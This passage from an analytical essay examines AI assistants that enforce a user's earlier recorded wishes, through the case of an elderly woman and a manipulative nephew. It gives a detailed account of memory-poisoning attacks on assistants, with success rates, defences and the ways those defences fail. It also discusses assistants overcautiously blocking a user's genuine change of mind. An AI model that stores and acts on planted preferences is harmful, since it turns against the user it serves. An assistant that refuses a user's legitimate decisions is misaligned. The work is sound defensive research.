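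DellaVigna and Malmendier favour overconfidence as the explanation, though they concede that pressure from sales staff could explain most of their findings. Sales pressure would not obviously explain the inflated predictions. The finding about cancellation is more troubling for Rosa. Members on the monthly contract could cancel in person or with a short letter, yet on average more than two full months passed between their last visit and the end of their membership. Rosa might also put off cancelling the March rule, even if her assistant let her cancel it at any time.

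The best test of a commitment that people design for themselves comes from the Philippines. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) randomly assigned half of a sample of 913 people in low-income areas to be offered a savings account with fixed regular deposits. Clients chose the penalty, above a set minimum, that they would pay to charity if they fell three deposits behind. Of the 423 people who received the offer, 114 accepted. The offer raised average savings at the bank by 429 pesos (about $10) compared with a control group.

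But 63 of the 114 clients defaulted and paid a penalty of roughly a day's wage. Thirty-five of them never made another deposit after the first. Bad luck doesn't explain this pattern well, because emergencies would have caused defaults throughout the savings period. John favors the explanation that people underestimated how strong a penalty they would need, and 80% had picked the minimum. Household conflict may also have contributed, since clients with less say over the family budget defaulted more often.

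Signing was a poor guide to what people wanted even a few days later. The bank collected the opening deposit one week after clients signed, and by then 45 of the 159 had dropped out.

Nobody designed John's account to exploit its users, and a client who regretted opening one could leave by paying the penalty. If an assistant enforced Rosa's rule with no way out, her loss would have no such limit. But John also offered a quarter of the sample an account that blocked withdrawals until a chosen date or savings goal, and there was some evidence that people facing heavy demands for money from relatives, friends and neighbours were more likely to take it. An assistant that refused all binding commitments would therefore deny Rosa a protection against relatives like her nephew.

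### From a first agreement to a larger one

The nephew could get Rosa to agree to the rule in stages, beginning by asking her to let him look at one transfer. *Compliance without pressure* (Freedman and Fraser, 1966) describes the experiments that gave this "foot-in-the-door" technique its name. In one, the researchers telephoned women in California and asked some of them a few questions about household soap. Days later, they asked whether a team of men could spend two hours going through the women's cupboards to list every product. About 53% of the women who had answered the first questions agreed, compared with 22% of those who heard only the large request.

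*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports that later studies tend to find small effects and that none has matched the original result. Its own direct replication found an effect in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and in neither country in 2013. The usual explanation for the effect is that people who agree to a small favour come to see themselves as helpful. Dolinski (2009) objects that people grant and refuse several requests on a normal day, so one more should hardly change how they see themselves.

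The evidence is better for the "low-ball", in which someone gets a person to agree and then makes the terms worse. *The low-ball compliance procedure* (Burger and Caputo, 2015) combined 19 studies with 1,749 participants. When the terms got worse after people had agreed, 53.7% still complied, compared with 32.6% of those who heard the worse terms from the start. These percentages come from adding up the raw counts from published studies only, so the true difference may be smaller. In two of the experiments the paper discusses, the effect shrank or disappeared if a different person made the second request, which suggests that people feel partly bound to the person they said yes to.

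Large increases seem to backfire. In one of the studies, 40.5% of people who had agreed to give $1.50 to a cancer charity went up to $2, but only 10.8% of those who had agreed to give 50 cents did. When the researchers asked for $2 outright, 26.3% agreed. If this holds outside such experiments, a patient nephew would extend his rule in small steps, starting with payments to strangers, then adding payments to tradesmen, and only much later gifts for her daughters.

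These studies concern single favours, and every participant was free to refuse the second request. If an assistant enforced the first agreement, the nephew would need only Rosa's initial consent, whether or not she later felt bound by it. *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique* combined 52 experiments with 19,528 participants and found that people comply more often when the person asking adds that they are free to refuse. The effect was medium-sized and stronger face to face. If the nephew tells Rosa that the rule is entirely up to her, she may be more likely to accept it.

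## Tampering with the stored record of preferences

Rosa's assistant checks large transfers against a written note of what she wanted in January. If her nephew can add a line to it saying that she wants him to manage the money, he may not have to persuade her of anything, because the assistant will defer to a preference she never had.

Security researchers use the term *memory poisoning* for causing an assistant to store false or misattributed information that steers its later behaviour. In most of their experiments, a stranger hides the information in a web page, email or document that the assistant reads. A relative who knows the passcode to Rosa's phone can plant it more easily.

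### How an assistant's memory works

A language model on its own retains nothing between conversations, so an assistant with memory keeps a separate store of notes about its user. A note must go through three stages to have any effect: writing, retrieval and use.

In some products the model decides when to write a note. In others a separate program, the memory manager, scans the conversation and saves what seems worth keeping. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) distinguish four occasions when an assistant writes to memory: when someone explicitly tells it to remember something, when it follows a standing instruction to save whatever looks relevant, when it condenses a long conversation into a summary, and when it turns a completed task into a procedure for next time. A note can therefore be stored even if nobody asked the assistant to remember anything.

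When a later request comes in, the assistant has to retrieve the note. Some assistants give the model every stored note each time. Others search for the notes closest in meaning to the request, or have a second model pick out the relevant ones. The model then has to use the note when deciding what to say or do.

A false note harms the user only if it gets through all three stages, so the attacker's chance of success is a product:

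$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{written}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{written}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

If an assistant saves 90% of the false notes an attacker tries to plant, retrieves half of those and acts on a third of the ones it retrieves, the attack works 15% of the time. The overall risk can therefore be modest even when the success rate at one stage is high.

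### False memories planted through documents

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) measured the three stages separately. The attacker controls only a document that the user asks the assistant to read, and he wants the assistant to save a false memory about the user while reading it. He cannot see the memory store or change it directly, and he takes no part in later conversations.

The researchers built 700 pairs, each combining a false memory with a realistic document, such as a news article, a legal filing or code. In 500 pairs the false memory was about the user's preferences, beliefs or personal characteristics, and in the other 200 it was about actions the assistant should take. They tested six models current in spring 2026.

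When GPT-5.5 managed its own memory, it wrote the false memory in 99.8% of the 500 preference cases and 91.5% of the 200 action cases. With a separate memory manager, the figures fell to 75.0% and 46.5%. The manager received only the user's question and the assistant's reply, so it could save the false memory only if the reply included it. The rate also depended on the manager, ranging from 24.3% to 63.8% across five managers on a smaller sample of conversations.

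For the next two stages, the researchers started a new conversation without the document. A memory manager retrieved the false preference 90 to 95% of the time when the user asked about a related topic, and 3 to 8% of the time when the topic was unrelated. When the model was shown a false preference and the topic was related, the share of conversations affected ranged from 42% for GPT-5.4 to 85% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. For false memories about actions, the range was 60 to 89%.

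An appendix follows the same false memories through all three stages. These are the results for 100 false preferences, each followed by a conversation on a related topic:

| Model | Written | Retrieved, if written | Used, if retrieved | All three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 96% | 46% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 95% | 61% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 88% | 83% | 52% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 99% | 95% | 73% | 69% |
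| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 97% | 83% | 74% |

GPT-5.4 stored nearly every false preference but acted on fewer than half of those it retrieved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored fewer but relied heavily on the ones it did store. On unrelated topics, no model stored, retrieved and acted on more than 1% of the false preferences.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly resisted the false memories about actions, writing 6.5% of the 200. The full attack succeeded in 3% of cases on related topics, compared with 60 to 66% for the other four models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also often told the user that the document contained a hidden instruction. When the other models didn't obey the instruction, they usually ignored it without telling the user. The warning is useful because it lets the user know that somebody attempted an attack.

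But this resistance did not extend to preferences, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 64.2% of the 500. This is a problem for anchoring because an anchor consists of preferences. A sentence about what someone likes or wants looks harmless, and models treat it as background they should take into account. Pulipaka and colleagues found that models often treated invented health conditions, religious practices or money troubles as real constraints and changed their answers to fit.

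The researchers also tried some attacks on the live websites, where ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts. Because these attacks had already worked in the laboratory, the result shows that the laboratory set-up resembled the real products, but it isn't an estimate of how often a new attack would succeed.

Attackers can also tamper with the record through ordinary email. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent false information to five kinds of assistant through emails and calendar invitations. The assistants stored it about 98% of the time and later acted on it about 60% of the time. In one scenario, an email says that a colleague's address has changed, and the assistant later sends the user's message for that colleague to the attacker. An email saying that Rosa's daughter has changed banks would work the same way.

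### True statements recorded as someone else's

An attacker can poison a record of preferences with statements that were true when somebody made them. Bu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Is it my preference?*, studied AI agents that read one another's posts on a simulated social platform. The attacker's agent published a post quoting a conversation in which its own user stated a preference for a particular tool, and the post correctly said whose conversation it was. When the victim's agent read the post and updated its memory, it tended to record the preference as the victim's.

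Across five memory systems and six models, the victim's agent then chose the attacker's tool for 92.37% of requests on average, although every tool would have had about the same chance without the attack. In a second version, the agent also picked up a preference, such as for more accurate results, and the attacker's tool description suggested that personal data would improve the results. The agent chose the tool and handed over the data 69.57% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 18% for one combination of model and memory system to 97% for another.

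The error occurred when the agents wrote their notes. In the three systems that Bu and colleagues examined closely, between 76% and 99% of the relevant notes attributed the preference to the victim's user and left out the attacker. When asked whose preference each note recorded, these systems chose their own user at least 92% of the time.

The same mistake can happen without an attacker, as when an assistant recorded the audiobook suggestion as its user's own preference. If Rosa's assistant reads a family message in which her nephew describes how he likes to handle money, it might save his preferences as hers. A security check that looks for lies would miss this error because the nephew's message is honest.

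### Companies that already try it

The clearest evidence from outside the laboratory concerns advertising. In February 2026, security researchers at Microsoft reported more than 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, that tried to plant recommendations in AI assistants' memories. The researchers found these prompts in links from 60 days of email traffic. Companies usually put the prompt behind a button that offered to summarise a web page. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in, which asked it to summarise the page and to remember the company as a trusted source.

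Every company was a real business, and several prompts promoted health or financial sites. Anyone could get free software for adding such buttons to a website. Microsoft counted attempts but did not establish how many changed an assistant's memory. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft's researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had earlier reported in its own assistant, Copilot.

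Checking only the channel through which each entry arrived would not protect a preference record from the planted request. The request appears in the box where the user types, from her own account, after she clicked something, so the assistant would conclude that she had asked for it.

Some attacks work without any visible request to remember. Seo, Choi and colleagues (2027), in *MEMORY Wins All*, put slanted but ordinary-looking comments under popular social media posts. They also wrote an add-on that summarises social media for the user and saves some comments, using a rule that selected theirs. In two of four tasks, the assistant's later answers favoured the attacker's view at least 96% of the time on six lighter models and 91% on GPT-5.5. The add-on passed all eight security scanners the researchers tried. However, the attack requires the user to install the add-on, and it planted opinions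 about public topics, not claims about what the user wants.

### What makes a memory system easier to poison

In one of two benchmarks that compare memory systems under attack, Dash and colleagues tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, on 3,240 cases. Both agents used the same underlying model, so differences in their results come from how they handle memory. HERMES saved the attacker's content to memory in 66.67% of cases and OpenClaw in 34.25%. Of the content each agent saved, 64.70% influenced a later session in HERMES and 17.40% in OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall attack success rate of about 43% for HERMES and 5% for OpenClaw.

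Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to two design choices. HERMES saves information more freely, and it loads its memory into every new session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model initiates a search. The difference was greatest for false facts that looked like routine background information, which HERMES stored 64.50% of the time and OpenClaw 8.33%. The features that make HERMES more vulnerable also help an agent with long tasks, so designers have a reason to keep them.

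Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, kept the agent fixed and varied the memory system. They planted one malicious instruction in something the agent read during its first task and then followed the agent through a series of ordinary tasks. They ran 93 such series with each system, first with a basic attack and then with one that they had refined against that system:

| Memory system | What it gives the model | Later tasks in which it retrieved the basic attack | Series in which the basic attack worked at least once | Same, refined attack |
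|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes on whole sessions | 90% | 46% | 71% |
| Memora | Facts, with links back to the original sessions | 86% | 39% | 67% |
| Letta | Layered memory with a core that stays in view | 65% | 17% | 51% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 57% | 15% | 40% |
| Graphiti | Relations between people and things | 33% | 25% | 30% |

All the systems were vulnerable, but the two that supplied whole notes or original sessions retrieved the malicious instruction most often because they preserved more of it. Mem0 stored the basic attack in only 61% of series, probably because it sometimes dropped the instruction when reducing a session to facts. Graphiti stored nearly everything but returned only short statements about relations, which often left the instruction out.

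A long history of harmless conversation also helped. In a further test with more varied tasks, the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary sessions, and every system then retrieved the attack less often. Letta's retrieval rate fell from 56% to 8%, and the attack never worked on it, but it worked on Memora at least once in 45% of runs. A newly installed assistant has few genuine notes to retrieve instead of a false one, so it is probably most vulnerable in its first weeks, when its user is likely to record her wishes.

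Deleting the first false note may not remove the malicious instruction, because an agent that acted on it sometimes wrote a new note about what it had done, which preserved the instruction. With the refined attacks, in between 37% and 63% of the tasks where the agent retrieved poisoned material, that material included a note written or altered after the original. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such notes together can make the instruction look like an established practice.

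### Someone who has the phone

These experiments leave out the simplest attacker, someone who uses the person's own account. Pulipaka and colleagues gave their attacker no access to the memory store, Dash and colleagues excluded anyone who can act as the user, and Torres and colleagues assumed that user accounts are secure. But Rosa's nephew can pick up her phone while she is asleep, pose as her to tell the assistant that her nephew should manage her savings, and then delete the conversation.

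Research on partner abuse described this kind of attacker before assistants had memories. *A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed et al., 2018), a study with 89 participants, found that many abusers needed no technical skill. They were often what the paper calls "UI-bound" adversaries, people who get into the victim's account or device and use its ordinary screens and buttons. Strangers sometimes get in too. Torres and colleagues cite a June 2026 incident in which hackers took over Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's AI support chatbot into granting them access.

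Such a person can avoid most of the difficulties of the writing stage, because the memory feature is designed to save notes on request. Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether two of their defences stopped assistants from saving things when the user asked directly, and all the models still saved them reliably. A usable product reasonably requires this, but a nephew typing on Rosa's phone would be making the same kind of direct request.

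The nephew can also delete what Rosa said in January. Microsoft advises users to open the list of saved memories from time to time and delete any they don't recognise, and he could use the same screen to delete hers. Her record would then contain his entry but not hers, and the deletion would be visible only if the company keeps a history of deletions and someone asks for it.

None of these studies measured how often relatives or partners tamper with an assistant's memory, and it is unknown how many people try. Tampering takes so little skill that a low success rate would be surprising.

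### Defences and their failures

One approach is to screen what the assistant reads, which works best against text that openly gives orders. The strongest of four detectors that Dash and colleagues tested caught 84% of attacks with recognisable warning signs and 43% of those that looked like ordinary information. Adapting this detector to memory poisoning did not help. Torres and colleagues found a wider gap when they had a ChatGPT model look for injected commands. It detected 85% of their bluntly worded messages and 6% of the polite ones. In Bu and colleagues' study, an AI reviewer rated the misleading posts harmless in all five subject areas.

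Seo and colleagues instead proposed checking information as it enters memory. Their check detected 82.1% of the planted entries and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the genuine ones. If 10 entries in 1,000 were planted, it would catch about eight of them and also flag about 55 genuine entries. In a preference record, these false alarms are serious because each genuine entry the check removed could be something the person wanted the assistant to remember.

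Designers can also instruct the assistant not to update its memory from outside content unless the user directly confirms the information. When Pulipaka and colleagues tested this rule, GPT-5.5 still wrote 94.6% of the false preferences, compared with 99.8% without it. An automatically refined version of the instructions reduced the figure to 1.2%, but it rose to 15.2% when the attack was adapted to the defence. On Kimi-K2.6 with the refined instructions, the basic attack succeeded 6.2% of the time and the adapted attack 64.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote no false preferences under the refined instructions, so how well this defence works depends heavily on the model.

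The failed rule was only a request to the model. Software could enforce confirmation by showing Rosa the exact note and saving it only after she approves, but these studies did not test this. It should stop most notes that a stranger plants in a document, provided she reads them before approving. It would not stop the nephew, because he would approve the note himself, or Rosa would approve it if he had already persuaded her.

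*Provenance* is the record of who supplied a stored item, when, and through which channel. Dash and colleagues recommend tracking it so that an assistant can give less weight to notes from untrusted sources, but they say current systems have no robust way to do so. Bu and colleagues' experiment shows that a source label is not enough. Every post on their platform carried a label naming the agent that wrote it, and the label stayed attached while the victim's agent updated and searched its memory. The agents still misattributed the preferences because the label identified who published the post, not whose preference it described.

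When a note named the right person, agents followed it in only about 8 to 9% of cases, compared with more than 90% when it named the wrong one. A useful provenance record would therefore have to show whose preference each entry is, as well as where the text came from. Even then, it would list the nephew's midnight entry as Rosa's own, entered from her phone and account.

The most thorough defence in these studies is AM-Sentry, which Torres and colleagues designed to check notes both when the assistant saves them and when it retrieves them. In its strictest form, a model scores each proposed note on seven points, including how far to trust the source and whether the note contradicts existing memories. A separate screen removes retrieved notes that look unsafe. Together, the two checks cut the email attacks' average success rate to below 12% for three of the four models and to 20% for the fourth,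 a small Llama model. The assistants lost little accuracy, even on questions about deadlines and contacts that had changed. But Torres and colleagues did not test the defence against attackers who know about it and adapt.

AM-Sentry also favours the person with the phone, because it gives "user" the highest trust of any source. This is reasonable if the account is secure. A note from a fully trusted source gets 0.3 of the 0.4 points it needs to pass before the system counts most of the other items, although it must also pass a separate check for harmful potential. Contradicting existing notes can lower its score by up to 0.1. If the nephew writes his forged entry first, it gets full marks for its source, and Rosa's later correction scores slightly lower because it contradicts his entry, though it would usually still pass. At retrieval, however, the screen can remove a note for contradicting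 trusted information, and by then his entry may count as trusted.

### Why anchoring raises the stakes

None of these experiments tested an anchored assistant, so any claim about how anchoring affects memory poisoning is an inference. The main reason to expect anchoring to make it worse is that users can fairly easily override a false preference in an ordinary assistant. If Rosa's ordinary assistant suggests consulting her nephew about a transfer, she can tell it not to, and it will normally comply. An anchored assistant would treat her objection as a later statement that conflicts with the record, and might follow the forged preference instead.

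Anchoring would also make it easier for an attacker to exploit a false preference once it is stored. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 stored 94% of the false preferences, but the whole attack succeeded only 41% of the time because the model often ignored what it had stored. A strongly anchored assistant would have to consult the record before every large transfer and follow what it found. If it always did both, and today's memory systems were carried over unchanged, the success rate would rise to 94%. Designers could offset this by making it much harder to add an entry to the anchor than to an ordinary memory.

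False entries might also gain support over time. Each month that the assistant lets the nephew decide about a payment, it may save a note that he did so. After a year, the record would contain a dozen notes consistent with his forgery and perhaps one, from January, that contradicts it. An assistant that looked for Rosa's most settled preference would then choose the one her nephew forged.

If a user can correct the record of her preferences whenever she likes, a nephew who has won her over can have her replace a true entry with a false one, and the record no longer protects her. One way to reduce this problem is to separate two complaints that ordinary memory systems treat alike. "I no longer want that" is a change of preference, which the assistant is supposed to examine in light of the record. "I never said that" is a claim about the past, which the assistant could check against her original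 message if it had kept it.

That check would expose most entries planted by strangers, since no message from Rosa would support them. The original messages would have to stay in an archive for people to inspect, because in Yang and colleagues' comparison the systems that fed such material back to the model retrieved the malicious instructions most often. The check would also help if Rosa, under her nephew's influence, denied what she said in January. It would not catch an entry he typed on her phone, because the archive would contain a matching message from her account.

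## Using the earlier self to overrule a real change of mind

Two years after recording her wishes, Rosa decides to buy the flat near her old friend. Her nephew, who was hoping to borrow the $40,000 himself, can use the record against her decision without changing it. Rosa lets him message her assistant about shopping and appointments, so he sends it a warning. He writes that she said her savings were for her care, but now she wants to spend them on a flat. He claims that her friend has manipulated her, and that the assistant should stick to what she wanted when she was thinking clearly.

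### The argument from the earlier self

Without the details, his argument runs like this:

1. Rosa said X when nobody was influencing her.
2. She now says not-X.
3. Therefore someone has captured her.
4. Therefore the assistant should enforce X.

An anchored assistant may well find this convincing, because it is the same reasoning the anchor is based on. If the nephew had talked Rosa into sending him $60,000, the same four lines would be accurate, and the assistant would be right to hold the payment.

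Even if Rosa spoke freely in January, somebody has to interpret what she said. She said the money was for her own care and didn't mention where she would live. Buying a flat five minutes from a friend who would notice if she fell may be a sensible way to spend it on her care. The nephew is treating her statement about what the money was for as a ban on buying property.

It is also doubtful that Rosa now says the opposite. Franklin-Hall notes in *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, 2024) that desires usually depend on assumptions about the facts. Perhaps Rosa assumed in January that she could manage her stairs. If she no longer can, she may still want the same thing but need a different home to get it.

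The weakest step is the inference that Rosa has been captured. It assumes that only manipulation could have changed her mind, and few people's minds are that fixed. Li and colleagues' volunteers, for example, often changed several preferences within weeks of an ordinary experience. Bagchi's *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People* argues that people who are still thinking, and who never have all the facts, should keep revising their commitments. Their reasons may build up for a long time before they change their minds. Other people can't see this happening, so the change looks sudden. The nephew may therefore be sincere when he says that the flat came out of nowhere.

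His argument, like the March rule's clause about scammers, makes every objection from Rosa count as further proof that someone has manipulated her. He could even use it against her decision to stop trusting him.

If the friend really is a swindler, the assistant would have good reason to hold the $40,000, but that wouldn't mean Rosa must stay in a house with stairs she can't climb. Blocking one suspicious payment is a much smaller step than enforcing everything she said two years ago.

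### The case for keeping an anchor

The anchor's defenders can fairly reply that without it, whoever persuades the user last gets their way. If an assistant always follows Rosa's latest request, anyone who can win her over for an afternoon can get at her savings. Hackenburg and colleagues found that much of the effect of a single conversation fades within months, but a bank transfer made that same afternoon isn't reversed when the effect fades. A manipulated person will also insist that her change of mind is real. If her insistence were always enough to make the assistant set the anchor aside, the anchor would fail in exactly the cases it was meant for.

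This is a strong reason to give the earlier preference some weight, but it shows only that a reversal might be capture. A rule that always favours the earlier preference has the opposite fault, because it favours whoever influenced Rosa before she recorded her wishes.

The defenders' argument is most convincing when the payment is hard to recover, the request comes soon after contact with someone who stands to gain, and there is little time to reconsider. The $60,000 loan for the nephew's business fits that description. Buying a flat usually takes weeks and involves a solicitor, and Rosa could sell the flat if she regretted it, though probably at some cost. The argument therefore gives the assistant much less reason to obstruct the purchase than the loan.

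### Which self has authority?

The nephew could concede that Rosa's change of mind is genuine but argue that the earlier Rosa was the better judge. Philosophers have debated this for decades, mostly in connection with dementia. *Advance Directives* (Carter, 2022) retells their standard case. Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease, painted the same picture every day and seemed to read her mystery novel in no particular order. A medical student who met her thought her one of the happiest people he had known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked readers to imagine that, while still well, she had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she ever developed dementia, and to consider whether her doctors should now let her die.

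Dworkin thought they should follow the document. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) observed that we can consider such a person as she is now or in light of her whole life, and that the two views may conflict. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), he distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a painting session, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life go well as a whole. Margo still has experiential interests, but Dworkin held that she can no longer form a view about her critical interests, so the last view she formed still counts.

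Dworkin also argued from autonomy. He thought we respect people's choices to protect their ability to live by their own sense of what matters. He rejected the explanation that people usually know what is good for them, since we also respect the choice to smoke. On his view, if someone has lost that ability altogether, autonomy no longer gives us a reason to respect her present wishes, but it still gives us a reason to follow the document she signed.

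Rebecca Dresser, a professor of law, gives priority to the patient as she is now. One of her arguments, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* summarises it, is that a decision made today can affect only the present and the future, so it can't serve interests the patient no longer has. Dworkin's side replies that some past interests can still be satisfied. For example, if a sailor cared about his wooden boat, we can preserve it for his sake after his death.

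According to Carter, Dresser also points out that someone who signs such a document doesn't yet know what living with dementia will be like for her. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Dresser concluded that doctors should sometimes disregard instructions to hasten death if patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. She still favoured limits on such documents in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018).

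In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Agnieszka Jaworska disputes Dworkin's claim that patients like Margo can no longer form critical interests. She argues that a person can value something without a view of her whole life, provided she thinks she is right to value it, ties it to her self-respect and doesn't want it only for the experience. Someone with Alzheimer's disease may be too confused to arrange a visit from her family and still value family in this sense. Jaworska thinks the patient's carers should help her act on that value instead of going back to what she used to think. In later work, Jaworska set an even lower threshold, the capacity to care about something.

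None of these views helps the nephew. Dresser and Jaworska would both give priority to what Rosa wants now, because she can enjoy her life, value her friendship and explain her plans. Dworkin would too, since according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he gives the earlier self authority only after a much more general loss of capacity than trouble with one complicated decision. Franklin-Hall finds two reasons in Dworkin's work for ordinarily deferring to a person's current view. A good that she doesn't endorse at all contributes little to her life, and living by one's own present convictions has value.

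To get any support from Dworkin, the nephew would have to claim that Rosa has lost her mental capacity. That gives him a motive to present an ordinary change of mind as confusion. If he asks the assistant to note each time she forgets a name, he can later use those notes to support the claim.

### Parfit's young Russian

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) offers a better case for holding a competent person to an earlier wish. A young nineteenth-century Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in a few years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased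 to exist.

In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. Parfit thinks she might plausibly feel bound to refuse, out of loyalty to the young man she married. In *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973), the young man calls his future self a "later self", but in the 1984 version he calls it a "corrupted later self". By adding "corrupted", he assumes in advance that any change will be for the worse, much as the nephew does when he says that Rosa was thinking clearly in January.

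Parfit says most of us believe that someone of sound mind can always release other people from a commitment made to him, whatever its terms, and he doesn't conclude that earlier preferences generally override later ones. In his example, a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. Addiction, severe pain and the Sirens' song are exceptions because they cloud judgment.

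The wife can therefore refuse either because she thinks her husband can no longer judge well or because she thinks that, in a sense, he is no longer the man she made the promise to. Parfit sets the first reason aside and relies on the second.

Rosa's nephew therefore faces a dilemma. If she is still the same person and of sound mind, she can withdraw her January instruction. If she has become a different person in Parfit's sense, it is unclear why the January Rosa should control her money. Parfit raises the objection that people can commit only their present selves, and gives it some force. The wife avoids this problem because she made her own promise to the young man and feels bound to him.

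Her motives also make her easier to trust than the nephew. By refusing, she helps give away an estate she could have kept living on, whereas he hopes to borrow what Rosa doesn't spend. And two years of growing tired of her stairs are weak grounds for saying that Rosa has become a new self. Parfit accepts that no fixed criteria determine when a new self begins and that people can use such language insincerely, like the bank robber he imagines blaming this morning's robbery on his past self.

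### Tests for a genuine change

If Rosa's present wishes normally have authority, the assistant needs a way to recognise exceptions. Several tests are based on how she came to change her mind or how she regards the change, so they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the flat.

Franklin-Hall asks whether the person can still understand what she used to value and why. If dementia has taken that understanding away, she hasn't really revised the old value, and it keeps some authority. In one of his cases, Ms. Bell, who has advanced dementia, happily gives away heirlooms she used to want to keep in the family. When her daughter reminds her of this, she jokes and changes the subject. If Rosa can say what she wanted in January and why a flat now seems better, she has revised her view, and the new one should count.

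Rosa would pass this test, but she might also pass it if her nephew had manipulated her. She could accurately recall that she wanted to leave money to her daughters and then explain that they call only when they need something. Franklin-Hall mentions freedom from manipulation as a possible further condition but leaves it aside. His test can therefore distinguish a change of mind from a loss of understanding, but it wasn't designed to detect a manipulator.

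Carter adapts a test from the philosopher John Christman, under which a desire is authentic if the person wouldn't deeply reject it after reflecting on it across a variety of circumstances. Suppose an alcoholic gives his partner the key to his wine cooler and tells her not to return it, even if he asks. If he would reject his craving once it had passed, she should keep the key. But Carter concludes that if the man is truly alienated from his plan to stop drinking, the plan is not yet a settled part of his character.

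For Rosa, the assistant could ask whether she would still want the flat after a month away from her friend, or still want to lend the $60,000 after a month away from her nephew. The question is useful, and sometimes she can answer it by spending the month away. If someone else answers for her, the answer depends on who that person is, and her nephew will readily give the assistant one that serves his own interests.

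A third test, from work on AI alignment, treats a change in someone's values as legitimate to the extent that she directs the process herself and can slow, stop or redirect it. For example, one man doesn't care for jazz but suspects he is missing something, so he keeps going to concerts until he loves it. A woman comes to love jazz because she joins a cult that worships it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Both end up with the same taste, so whatever is wrong with her case must lie in how she acquired it.

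This fits Rosa's two requests fairly well. She visited her friend four times, looked at several flats and could have dropped the idea after any visit. But her nephew sat beside her whenever they discussed his business and told her the offer would close on Friday.

Many cases are less clear. Someone whose video app keeps recommending jazz may become obsessed with it without meaning to, though nobody forced her. Widowhood, illness and falling in love also change what people want, and people rarely steer those changes. A strict version of the test would therefore reject some of the most important genuine changes in a person's life. It might also reject a course of treatment that someone chooses freely but can't safely stop halfway. Yet it might miss a manipulator who works through a series of pleasant chats, because his target may feel free to leave each one.

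The assistant also sees little of this. It may have Rosa's calendar and messages, but it doesn't know what her friend said over lunch. If the nephew describes four visits as grooming, the calendar can't show whether he is right.

If self-determination makes a change legitimate, blocking that change does harm too. An assistant that refuses to help Rosa with the flat interferes with her ability to direct her own life, which the test was meant to protect. A cautious assistant therefore can't assume that refusing is safe.

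### How often a flagged change is genuine

If designers turn one of these tests into a detector that flags suspicious reversals, its usefulness depends heavily on how common capture is. Suppose 95 of every 100 reversals are genuine and 5 are captures, and the detector flags 80% of the captures and 10% of the genuine changes. On average, it flags 4 captures and 9.5 genuine changes, so about 70% of the people it flags have really changed their minds.

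In general, if *g* is the proportion of reversals that are genuine, *f* the false-alarm rate and *d* the proportion of captures that the detector catches, then

$$P(\text{genuine} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{g f}{g f + (1-g) d}$$

Now suppose the detector takes reports from relatives, and manipulators learn to send messages saying "she is not herself". If these reports raise the false-alarm rate to 30% and catch no more captures, about 88% of the flagged reversals are genuine. The table also shows a riskier group, such as people making large gifts to someone they have recently met, in which 30 of every 100 reversals are captures:

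| Captures per 100 reversals | False-alarm rate | Captures flagged | Genuine changes flagged | Share of flags that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 4 | 9.5 | 70% |
| 5 | 30% | 4 | 28.5 | 88% |
| 30 | 10% | 24 | 7 | 23% |
| 30 | 30% | 24 | 21 | 47% |

These rates are invented, and the real ones could be much better or worse. But whenever capture is much rarer than genuine change, a detector can catch most captures and still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

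Such a detector can still be useful. With the lower false-alarm rate, it wrongly stops about 2.4 people for every capture it catches. If a wrong stop delays someone by a day and a missed capture loses someone her savings, the detector is well worth using. With the adversary's reports, the figure rises to about 7.1. If a flag makes the assistant refuse permanently, so that Rosa loses the flat, even 2.4 may be too many. A flag could justify a question or a short delay much more easily than enforcing the earlier wish.

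The 30% is also an average over all users, and the nephew is interested only in Rosa. If the detector flags anyone whose relative complains, he can get every one of her decisions flagged while barely changing the average.

How much the nephew's report should count depends on whether he would have sent it anyway. A warning is evidence of capture only if it is more likely when capture has happened than when it hasn't. If a daughter who has never objected to her mother's spending suddenly rings in alarm, her call may well be evidence. The nephew would object to the flat whether or not the friend was honest, so his objection shouldn't change the assistant's estimate. If he were the one who had captured Rosa, he would be most likely to complain when she started to escape his influence.

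### Choosing which earlier self to quote

In the example so far, Rosa has expressed only one earlier view. But an assistant that has talked to her for two years will have dozens of her remarks about money, and some will contradict others. The nephew can choose which ones to quote.

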